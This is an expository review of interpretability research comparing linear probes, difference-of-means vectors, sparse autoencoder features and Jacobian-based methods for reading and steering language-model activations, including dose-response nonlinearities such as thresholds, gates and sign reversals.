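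Park and colleagues prove that dual steering finds the activation that changes the model's predictions least among all those with a given probe score. Under an additional assumption about how the concept divides the vocabulary, this activation also changes unrelated aspects of the predictions least. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person forms, dual steering moved probability from words such as "maintain" to "maintains", while adding the probe's weights also gave a good deal of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". The theory assumes an accurate probe and applies only where the activation directly determines the probabilities, as it does after the last layer.

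Adding an output-side vector can still work very well. Galeone and colleagues removed code fences by adding the difference between two rows of the output matrix. The model uses those rows as weights to read the last activation, so in this case the vector for reading also works well for steering.

### Methods that read and write

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes several interpretability methods as pairs of maps. An encoder turns an activation into features that people can understand, and a decoder turns edited features back into an activation. For the logit lens, the encoder is the output matrix and the decoder is its pseudoinverse, which finds the activation whose token scores are closest to the edited ones. A probe has only an encoder, so the researcher has to choose how to edit the activation, and usually adds the probe's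 weights to it.

A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for detecting features (the encoder) and for reconstructing the activation from them (the decoder). *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites Haufe and colleagues' argument as a reason to treat the decoder's weights, not the encoder's, as a feature's direction. The encoder's weights have to suppress other activity to detect the feature, while the decoder's weights describe what the feature contributes to the activation.

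The distinction also affects how researchers carry directions from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of models from different families. A steering vector is a change in an activation, so they multiplied it by the map from the first model to the second. A probe measures activations, so they multiplied it by the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the transferred difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' criteria.

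### Comparisons of the two vectors

Image networks allow a direct check on filters and patterns, because researchers can make pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added a timestamp to some pictures of melanoma so that a network learned to use it as a shortcut. They took the change in activations between the stamped and unstamped versions of a picture as the true direction. In every layer they tested, and on two other datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a trained classifier's direction was, though the classifier separated the groups better.

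The first of these results is partly true by construction, because the difference of means itself estimates the average change between such pairs. In a more informative experiment, Pahde and colleagues retrained the network to be less sensitive along the estimated direction, then measured how much of the evidence for its decision came from the stamp. That share fell from 62% to 26% when the direction came from the difference of means, but only to 54–60% when it came from one of four kinds of classifier. In another type of network, the share barely fell with any of the directions.

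The choice of direction also affects Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test, which takes the dot product of a concept's direction with the gradient. Pahde and colleagues simulated a network that ignored the concept. The difference of means correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but with the classifier's weights, the result depended on the direction of unrelated noise, so the test could indicate an influence that did not exist.

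In 2023, Li and colleagues, and separately Marks and Tegmark, studied directions for truthfulness in language models and found that the difference of means could steer better than a trained probe. AxBench (2025) extended the comparison to 500 concepts and many more methods. The table shows scores from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

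| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (vectors trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high in steering. Of the twelve methods, the probe ranks second in detection and last in steering. Sparse autoencoder features are much worse detectors than the probe but steer better.

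In AxBench, a language model rates each response for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A vector can therefore score badly because it has no effect or because it garbles the text, and the probe's low overall score does not show which happened.

The scores also depend on how researchers use a method. Jørgensen and Hansen used labeled text to choose autoencoder features and set the steering strength separately for each one, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. Their features scored close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights, although prompting still did better. The original ranking therefore understated what autoencoder features can do, and it may have understated the probe too.

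Sadeghi and Becker's comparison deals with the question of strength more carefully. They tested a whole family of directions between the probe and the difference of means:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here λ is a number the researcher chooses, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the optimal probe, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. The steering effect of each direction was measured at the strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount, so that no direction could appear more effective simply because it disturbed the model more.

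The test covered ten depths in each of three models, for truthfulness and for sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions were. This is the strongest evidence that the pattern is usually a better vector to add than the filter.

For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text to find the direction and to steer. Some filtering may therefore help when the two kinds of text differ, but the right amount depends on the concept, the layer and the steering method.

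Bhalla and colleagues report a failure that the distinction between filters and patterns doesn't explain. They steered four models toward simple topics such as coffee, chess and yoga, and counted an attempt as successful if the word appeared in the output. Their probes classified every test example correctly, but steering with them took much larger changes to the activations than steering with the logit lens. The same was true of difference-of-means vectors. These vectors pointed in similar directions to the probes, so replacing one with the other could not have helped much.

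The researchers suspect that both vectors had picked up accidental features of the training sentences. They also suggest that such vectors tend to represent words already in the text, while the logit lens represents the word that comes next. Judging success by whether a particular word appears favors the logit lens, which works with individual tokens and could not be used to make the models write in French.

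### Splitting a truth probe into features

A direction that influences behavior may do so through only a small part of what it contains. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and erasing its whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers.

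The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe. They also used gradients to rank the features by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

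Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and up to 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from garbled output. The gap was smaller when the researchers derived the rankings from half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

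The size of the edit does not explain the difference. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, yet removing them changed fewer answers. A high gradient was not enough either, since removing the 16 features with the highest gradients changed only 5.4% of answers. Some of these features may rarely be active, so removing them would do little even if the output is sensitive to them.

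Tiwari and colleagues got better results by also considering how active each feature was. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's scores changed 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as erasing the entire direction. The probe therefore contained useful information about what influences the model, but choosing features by their alignment with its weights was a poor way to extract it.

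This study does not directly test whether noise cancellation makes a probe steer badly. Its truth direction came from a regression that predicts activations from labels, which makes it closer to a pattern than a filter. The study left out an ordinary logistic probe because the probe's most important features depended too much on regularization. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every setting, but its top 30 features with the strongest regularization barely overlapped with its top 30 without regularization. Probes with nearly equal accuracy thus had very different weights, as the regression theory would predict.

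The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, and it removed features instead of adding a vector. Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate. The shared features therefore influence which answer the model gives, but the experiment does not show that adding a vector along them would make the model more truthful.

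## How strongly later layers respond to a small push

The probe's weights and the difference of means both come from stored activations, so neither reflects how later layers respond to a push. Shafran and Geva measured this response by calculating how much a small push raises the probability of words that express a concept. They split the result into three factors, any of which can make the push fail.

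### From a push to a probability

A language model's last step makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Let d = Jv list how fast each token's score changes as the push grows, and let d̄ be the average of these rates, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. For a small push of strength α, the probability pᵢ of token i changes by

change in pᵢ ≈ α pᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)

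A token therefore gains probability only if its score rises faster than the average.

Shafran and Geva represent a concept by a set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. They set rᵢ to 1 for tokens in the set and to 0 for all others, so the concept's total probability P is the sum of rᵢpᵢ. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

change in P ≈ α Σ rᵢpᵢ(dᵢ − d̄) = α Cov(r, d)

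where the covariance weights each token by its current probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations (SD) and a correlation, so

change in P ≈ α × SD(d) × SD(r) × Corr(r, d)

SD(d), the push's capacity, measures how much the push moves token scores relative to one another. SD(r), the concept's responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), so it peaks when the concept's probability P is one half and approaches zero as P nears 0 or 1. Corr(r, d), the alignment, is positive if the concept's tokens tend to gain more than the rest. The product of the three factors is v · g, the earlier formula for a small push, with the concept's probability as the output y.

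Suppose a model can write only "wonderful", "terrible" or "long", and only "wonderful" is praise. The table lists probabilities and score changes in that order. The last column gives the change in the probability of "wonderful" per unit of α.

| Case | Probabilities | Score changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push works | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
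| All scores rise equally | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |
| "Wonderful" is very unlikely | 0.001, 0.375, 0.624 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| "Long" rises more | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 0, 3 | 1.35 | 0.40 | −0.26 | −0.14 |

In the last row, the score of "wonderful" rises but its probability falls, because the score of "long" rises more. The third row has the same score changes as the first, but all three factors are smaller because each depends on the current probabilities. The factors can therefore rise and fall together, even though they are separate terms in the formula.

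The formula is accurate only for small pushes. In the first row, it predicts a rise of 0.022 at α = 0.1, and the true rise is 0.023. At α = 1 it predicts 0.22, and the true rise is 0.27.

### Sensitivity in a few dozen directions

Shafran and Geva tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 50 concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. They had another model complete 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once in an ordinary way and once for each concept. A concept's tokens were those that appeared in its completions but in none of the ordinary ones. They used the same texts to compute a difference-of-means vector and train a linear probe for each concept at five depths in each model.

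The square of a vector's capacity is vᵀGv, where

G = JᵀFJ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

If this measure is right, a push of strength α should change the model's predictions by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of about α²/2 times the squared capacity. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The researchers tested this formula on 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128, and it closely matched the actual changes.

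The eigenvalues λ of G show how that sensitivity divides among directions. To summarize them, the researchers used the participation ratio:

effective number of directions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If k directions were equally sensitive and the others had no effect, the ratio would equal k. Its median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, which is about 1% of each model's dimensions. The ratio rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones.

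Thousands of other directions can still have an effect despite these low numbers. If one eigenvalue were 10 and a thousand others were 0.01 each, the effective number would be only 4, even though half of the total sensitivity would lie in the thousand weak directions. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses a related measure to divide the activations of a smaller Gemma model into "live" and "quiet" directions, and tries cutoffs that leave between 768 and 1,792 of the 2,304 directions live. Quiet directions differ from live ones only in degree, whereas directions in the null space in the example of two neurons and a muscle have no effect at all.

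Difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random vectors of the same length and 26% more than probe vectors. These advantages are modest. If 1% of the directions were equally sensitive and the rest had no effect, a vector entirely within that 1% would have about ten times the capacity of a random one, and a difference-of-means vector would have less than 4% of its squared length there.

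### Limits set by the context

To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva looked at which tokens gained probability when they steered. At strengths that left the text fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely received about 94.5% of the gains. Random vectors gave the same pattern, so the restriction comes mainly from the context, not the choice of vector. This still leaves many possible tokens, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200. But the result implies that a good vector for a concept may have little effect where the concept doesn't fit the text.

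The best direction for a concept also changes with the context. The researchers calculated it separately for eight neutral texts per concept:

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹JᵀFr

Here JᵀFr is the gradient of the concept's probability, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that raises the concept's probability most for a given amount of total change in the output. In early layers, these directions for the same concept in different texts were nearly at right angles to each other. In later layers their cosine similarity rose, but in most models it stayed below 0.2.

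Low cosines are weak evidence here. As *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, adding any vector from the null space of J to a steering vector doesn't change the effect of a small push, so two vectors with a low cosine can have the same effect. Shafran and Geva therefore also took the best direction from one text and measured its alignment in another. Its alignment was less than a tenth of that of the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

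Each of these directions was fitted to a single context, so the figures probably understate how well a vector averaged over many texts would transfer. Still, if alignment varies this much, a fixed vector should push some inputs the wrong way. That could help explain why about a third of the samples moved the wrong way when Braun and colleagues steered Llama 2.

### When one factor is low

In the main test, Shafran and Geva added difference-of-means vectors in 16,000 passages of web text, at the last token or one of the seven before it. They classed each factor as high in the top quarter of cases and low in the bottom quarter, then compared the eight combinations of high and low factors.

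When only capacity was low, the concept gained 84% less probability than when all three factors were high. When only responsiveness was low, it gained 95% less. When alignment was low, adding a concept's own vector could make the concept less likely. When all three factors were low, adding the vector had almost no effect.

Some of this is true by definition, because the effect of a small push is the product of the factors. The experiment also showed that the factors vary enough in ordinary text to matter. Exactly one factor was low in 26% to 31% of the cases compared.

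Alignment outweighs capacity in another of the paper's examples, where the researchers pushed toward "green" at different tokens of the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" therefore had the larger effect. The paper reports that it was 3.2 times as large, but its other figures imply about 2.1 times (0.88 / 0.14, divided by 3), because responsiveness was the same in both cases.

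A further experiment tested the product of the factors on longer texts. At every step of writing, the researchers steered only the quarter of token positions where this product predicted the largest gain. They measured the effect with a steering score that combined ratings of concept expression and fluency. Compared with steering a random quarter, steering these positions raised the score in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. Steering the quarter with the lowest predictions lowered it by about 16%.

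### Probes confined to sensitive directions

If probes steer badly because they use directions with little capacity, preventing them from using those directions should improve steering. Shafran and Geva averaged G over many texts and token positions and kept the 128 directions with the largest eigenvalues. They then trained what they call a causal probe, which is an ordinary linear probe whose weights are projected back onto these directions after every update.

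Causal probes had higher median steering scores than ordinary probes, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Their median detection accuracy was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%, even though they used just 128 directions, less than 4% of the total. Most of the information a probe needs was therefore available in directions that affect the output, but ordinary training does not favor those directions. Averaging G across texts still worked, so different texts must share some of their sensitive directions.

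Causal probes often did no better than the difference of means, which requires no gradients. They mainly show that probes steer poorly partly because of how their directions are chosen.

Capacity does not explain all of that trouble. Sadeghi and Becker's result favoring the difference of means held even when they matched every direction's KL divergence on neutral sentences, which roughly cancels differences in capacity. Responsiveness depends on the context, not the vector, so better alignment is the likely reason. The match is only approximate, because two vectors that disturb neutral text equally may disturb a particular task's text by different amounts.

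All of these results depend on measuring each concept by a list of tokens. Each list came from fewer than 250 sentences of each kind, so it may include ordinary words that appeared only in the concept's completions by chance. Some properties have no suitable list. For instance, no set of words marks a correct answer to a medical question, so the method could not easily be applied to Liu's attempt to correct such answers.

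The formula can add up effects on several later tokens, but it holds the text between them fixed. If a push changes the first word of an answer from "Yes" to "No" and the rest of the answer depends on that word, the formula leaves out most of the effect.

### Features chosen by input or by output

Researchers who steer with sparse autoencoders often choose a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared this with choosing features by their effect on the output. They first applied the logit lens to each feature's decoder weights to list the 20 tokens it should favor. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and measured the resulting probability and rank of the most likely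 token on the list.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". In Shafran and Geva's formula, the strong push had capacity but poor alignment with the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

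Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both.

The researchers then kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 and tested them on AxBench. The steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. Their claim of a two- to threefold improvement is based on this comparison. But in their own runs, unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the scores by about 86% and 21%. The benchmark also pairs each concept with one feature per layer, so filtering removes the concepts whose features score below 0.1. Because the output score is measured with a small steering experiment, it is useful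 for screening features but doesn't explain why some of them work.

Two later papers add to the case for testing effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most closely correlated with a behavior are often not the best ones for steering it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that late features can be hard to steer. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not reach the target effect at any tested strength.

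### Emotion inside and outside the answer readout

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested the difference between readable and influential directions by exchanging information between recordings. They asked five speech models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral, using two collections of recordings. The models answered correctly 47.4% of the time on average. A linear probe on the activation from which the model produced its answer was right 75.2% of the time.

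Part of this gap arose after the models had turned the activation into scores for the four options. Some models favored certain options regardless of the recording, and correcting this bias without labels raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points in all ten combinations of model and collection. The rest came from information that the four scores did not contain. On one collection, the best linear rule based on Phi-4-MM's option scores reached 35.4% accuracy, while a probe on the full activation reached 72.2%.

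Peng and Nuchged tested whether the extra information mattered by using pairs of recordings in which the same person spoke the same words with different emotions. In each version of the test, they replaced the part of one recording's activation that lay along four directions with the corresponding part from the other recording. One version used the four directions that the output matrix uses to score the options. Another used four directions outside this readout, chosen because a probe could read emotion from them. The control used four random directions outside the readout.

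Exchanging the readout directions changed the answer more often than the random exchange did, by 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points. For the directions that the probe found, the difference was at most 2.1 points. The outside directions made the answer reliably more likely to match the other recording's emotion in only one of the ten combinations, and then by about one point.

The researchers intervened at the layer where the logit lens gave the most accurate answers, which favored the readout directions because activations there should already fit the output matrix well. When they tried eight layers in the one exceptional combination, the outside directions had as much effect as the readout directions at layer 20. The outside directions also shifted the option scores toward the other emotion, though usually too little to change the answer. Emotion may also lie along more than four directions.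 The study therefore gives good evidence that these signals had little influence where the researchers tested them, but not that the models never use them.

### Steering with the Jacobian

If the effect of a push depends on later layers, a researcher can use the Jacobian to choose the push. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, start with a probe w on the last activation, carry it back to an earlier layer, and add

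t G⁻¹Jᵀw

where t sets the strength. In this formula, J gives the effect on the last activation instead of on the token scores, but G is the same matrix that defines capacity. At the last layer, J is the identity matrix, and the formula becomes the dual steering that Park and colleagues proposed. *FishBack* thus extends their method to the middle of the network, with a slightly modified inverse because G is nearly singular.

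Causal probes keep the directions with large eigenvalues, while G⁻¹ in *FishBack* gives more weight to those with small ones, because the two methods serve different purposes. Causal probes are used to find a push that has a large effect for its length. *FishBack* computes a push that produces a chosen change in the concept with the least change in everything else, even if that requires a longer vector.

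Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and compared methods at settings that gave the new form the same probability. In GPT-2 Small, the difference of means typically disturbed other predictions 1.4 times as much as *FishBack* did. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, the ratios were 1.8 and 2.2. *FishBack* did better in about 70% of these comparisons. Replacing G with the identity matrix made the side effects worse, so the gain came partly from G and not only from carrying the probe back through the network.

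The improvement in the larger models was no longer statistically significant in the deepest layers tested. The calculation also takes a few hundred partial runs of a large model for each case. Verb forms are a favorable test because specific tokens express them, and the experiments provide little evidence about behaviors such as honesty.

A robot-control model provides a different test because it outputs movements instead of words. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a probe for a quantity such as position and carries it back through the part of the network that produces actions. The resulting direction steers the robot, and the paper distinguishes it from a direction that only changes what the activation encodes about the robot's current state. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*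 (2026) uses the Jacobian to plan a curved path instead of a straight push, and finds that this path nearly matches one fitted to the model's natural activations.

Other methods average the Jacobian over many texts to find directions that work in general. One is the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026 to connect activations with the words a model may produce later. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the averaged response to a vector is a product:

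size of averaged response = average size × consistency across token positions × consistency across contexts

Each consistency term lies between 0 and 1. If a push raises an output by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average response is zero, even though every response is large. Averaging therefore suits a search for one fixed steering vector, but it can hide directions that matter greatly in particular contexts. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that the directions selected by averaging may account for any share of the variation in activations, however small.

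### Linear interfaces and the converse

One theoretical argument seems to link reading a property to controlling it after all. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the output matrix and the matrices in attention. They argue that any property that passes through such a map must lie in the same linear subspace in every context, which would explain why linear probes work so well.

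To prove this, suppose that a matrix W reads the activation h and that some weighted sum of its outputs, φᵀWh, always gives the property's value. Then w = Wᵀφ is a linear probe for the property, because w · h = φᵀWh. If two activations have the same value of the property, their difference is at right angles to w. But the proof assumes that the property is linearly decodable from W's output, so it cannot show that a network must make the properties it uses linearly decodable.

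It also doesn't imply the converse, that a network uses whatever a linear probe can decode. In the earlier example, the muscle's input is a linear function of its two neurons' activity, yet the difference between the neurons, which reveals the plan, has no effect on the muscle. A language model's output matrix W has far more rows than columns, so for almost any probe w, some weights φ satisfy Wᵀφ = w, which makes w · h a weighted sum of the token scores. But the researcher chooses those weights, and the model doesn't have to compute the sum. Changing w · h will alter some token scores, but if those tokens have almost no chance of appearing, the push has almost no capacity.

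An experiment by Saurez and colleagues also shows why a network can use information that a linear probe can't decode. They trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and replaced its linear output step with an MLP. The network answered about 95% of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on the activations that the MLP read was right only about 20% of the time. With other random starting points, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded. Ordinary transformers have a linear output step, but every layer also has an MLP, which can respond to combinations of values that no single direction captures.

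## Nonlinear readout

The gradient predicts the effect of a small push, but a push that changes behavior is often too large for that prediction to be accurate. To study larger pushes, researchers plot the output against the steering strength α. This dose-response curve would be a straight line if the output changed in proportion to the push.

The final step from scores to probabilities also bends the curve, so a bent curve doesn't prove that later layers respond nonlinearly. Suppose an answer's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of everything else) start at −4 and rise by 1 for each unit of α. The answer's probability is then 0.02 at α = 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.50 at 4, 0.88 at 6 and 0.98 at 8. If the model always writes the more likely of two answers, its output switches abruptly at α = 4. This effect alone may explain why code fences disappeared between strengths of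 2.5 and 3.5 in Galeone and colleagues' experiment.

This last step can even make a word's probability rise and then fall. Suppose "long", "wonderful" and "joyful" have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and steering raises their scores by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of α. The probability of "wonderful" climbs to 0.32 near α = 2, then drops to 0.02 at α = 6 because "joyful" overtakes it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that most words' probabilities rise and then fall in a simplified model whose scores are linear in α, while the total probability of the target concept keeps rising in an S-shape. The paper also found words whose probabilities rose and then fell in eleven real language models. The S-shape mostly held in those models, except where punctuation became the most likely output.

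Log-odds are therefore a better scale than probabilities for detecting a nonlinear readout.

### Thresholds

Let s be a probe's score, near 0 without the concept and near 10 with it, and let the output be

y = 1 if s > 5, otherwise 0

The probe separates the two groups perfectly, and the network uses the concept. But pushing s from 0 to 4 has no effect, while pushing it to 6 has the full effect. The dose-response curve is flat, jumps, and is flat again. The gradient is zero for both groups, so someone who tested only small pushes would wrongly conclude that the direction doesn't matter.

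Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found curves of this kind in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). They moved the activation after the first layer step by step from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and measured the change after the last layer. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, jumped partway, and then barely changed again. When the prompts ended in similar words, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly.

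The researchers call the flat areas stable regions. Untrained models had none, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Moving from one prompt to another changes many things at once, so these curves don't show how a model responds to a single concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested single concepts with difference-of-means vectors for 33 contrasts, such as male and female or rich and poor. They turned an activation at layer 2 toward each vector, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small turns had almost no effect, even in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers recorded the angle at which the response first crossed a set level, then repeated the test with mixtures of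 two vectors. They modeled the response as

response = F(w₁|f₁ · Δh|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · Δh|ᵖ)

where Δh is the change in the activation, f₁ and f₂ are the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are their sensitivities, and F is some function. If p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions crosses the threshold at the same size of push as either one alone. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. The median p was 2.30 for the concept vectors and about 2 for random directions, and five other models also gave values above 2 for concept vectors.

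Later layers therefore seem to treat these concepts differently from blends of them, but only slightly. With p at 2.3, an even mixture needs a push about 5% larger than a single concept does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as error correction, in which layers suppress the interference that arises when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They accept that the flat areas could instead reflect general robustness, or a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the normal range.

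For steering, the variation between directions may matter more. By one measure of the output, the most sensitive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least, so a steering strength that works for one vector may be far too low for another. Steering can also make large changes to the activation. In one example, the researchers turned an activation 30 degrees toward poverty, which gave it a new component half as long as the activation. The model then continued "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a man too poor to buy food.

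### Gates

A direction may matter only when another variable is on:

y = c × s, where c is 1 or 0

Suppose a prompt contains a film review and asks either whether the film is good or how long it is. A probe can read the review's sentiment in both cases. Steering along the sentiment direction gives a sloping dose-response line for the first question and a flat one for the second. Averaging over both kinds of prompt gives a line with a gentler slope, which looks like weak steering on every prompt. The gain signal that Darlington and Lisberger found in monkeys works the same way.

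Many language models have multiplications like this in their MLP layers. But these gates don't necessarily produce visible gating or a jump in the network's output. When Janiak and colleagues moved between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer switched sign, while the output usually jumped only once.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) reports a gate-like case in the output of Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts gave attributes to two names and asked about one, and the answer was one of two color words. Shu estimated a direction for whether the two names had the same attribute. It ranked new examples perfectly, even with only a quarter of the activation's coordinates, but this was an easy test because each ranking compared just four versions of a prompt.

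Shu then pushed along the direction and measured how this affected the model's choice between the color words. The table gives the average effect for two models, in thousandths of a unit of score. Shu uses "direct" and "alias" to name two ways of presenting the question.

| Answer words | Presentation | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | Direct | 2.37 | 6.54 |
| Red or blue | Alias | 2.21 | −1.76 |
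| Orange or purple | Direct | 2.32 | 6.26 |
| Orange or purple | Alias | 0.12 | −3.51 |

In Llama, the effect nearly vanished in one of the four conditions and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model also chose the right color only 63% of the time in that condition, compared with about 80% to 91% in the others. The push may have had no effect there because the model was hardly doing the task, an explanation that would not require a specific gate. Shu found the exception by trying all four conditions, so the result doesn't show how to predict where another exception would occur.

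### Sign reversals

If c can be −1 instead of 0, the same push has opposite effects in different contexts. Suppose s is the strength of a reviewer's feelings and y is the score of "wonderful" minus the score of "terrible". Stronger feelings raise y in a favorable review and lower it in an unfavorable one. A probe for strength of feeling can work equally well in both kinds of review. The dose-response curves are two lines with opposite slopes, and their average can be flat.

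Braun measured steerability as the slope of a line fitted to the average response at seven strengths. This score can therefore be near zero even when steering strongly changes the response to every question. Braun also counted the samples that moved the wrong way, and that count reveals such cases.

In the table, Qwen's effect changes from positive to negative when the presentation changes, even though the weights, the push and the answer words stay the same. The model could still do the task with the alias presentation, choosing correctly between red and blue 82% of the time. Shu cautions that the new presentation also changed the prompt's length and the position of the question, so the experiment does not isolate what reversed the sign. The effects are also tiny, since a change of 0.0065 in a score changes the odds by less than 1%.

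Shu found another kind of reversal in an image classifier. Shu slightly changed the background texture of bird photographs, measured how this shifted the score of one species relative to another, and then weakened the response of 384 units to the texture change by 10%. This increased the background's average effect on the choice between coot and brambling, so the units had been opposing that effect. But it reduced the background's effect on the choice between black swan and ruffed grouse, so the same units had been promoting that one. A second group of units showed the opposite pattern.

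Shu chose the units on one set of images and tested this prediction on 264 others. It held on average, but only 97 of the 264 images showed both changes for the first group. This kind of reversal does not require a nonlinear readout. Each comparison between species has its own weights, so even in a linear readout the same unit can have a positive weight for one comparison and a negative weight for another. Someone who steers with a vector that raises one output should therefore measure other outputs as well, even if every dose-response curve is straight.

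### Curved concepts

Some concepts lie along a curve. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives Monday a score of 1 and every other day at most 0.62, so it can pick out Monday without error. But a straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts through the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the center, where no day lies. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the center, so a straight push between neighboring days stays close to the curve.

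*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with points along either that curve or a straight line between two days.

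Steering along the curve moved the most likely answer through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day. On a dose-response plot for the straight line, the target day's probability would stay low and then rise abruptly, while the probability of unrelated words would peak near the middle.

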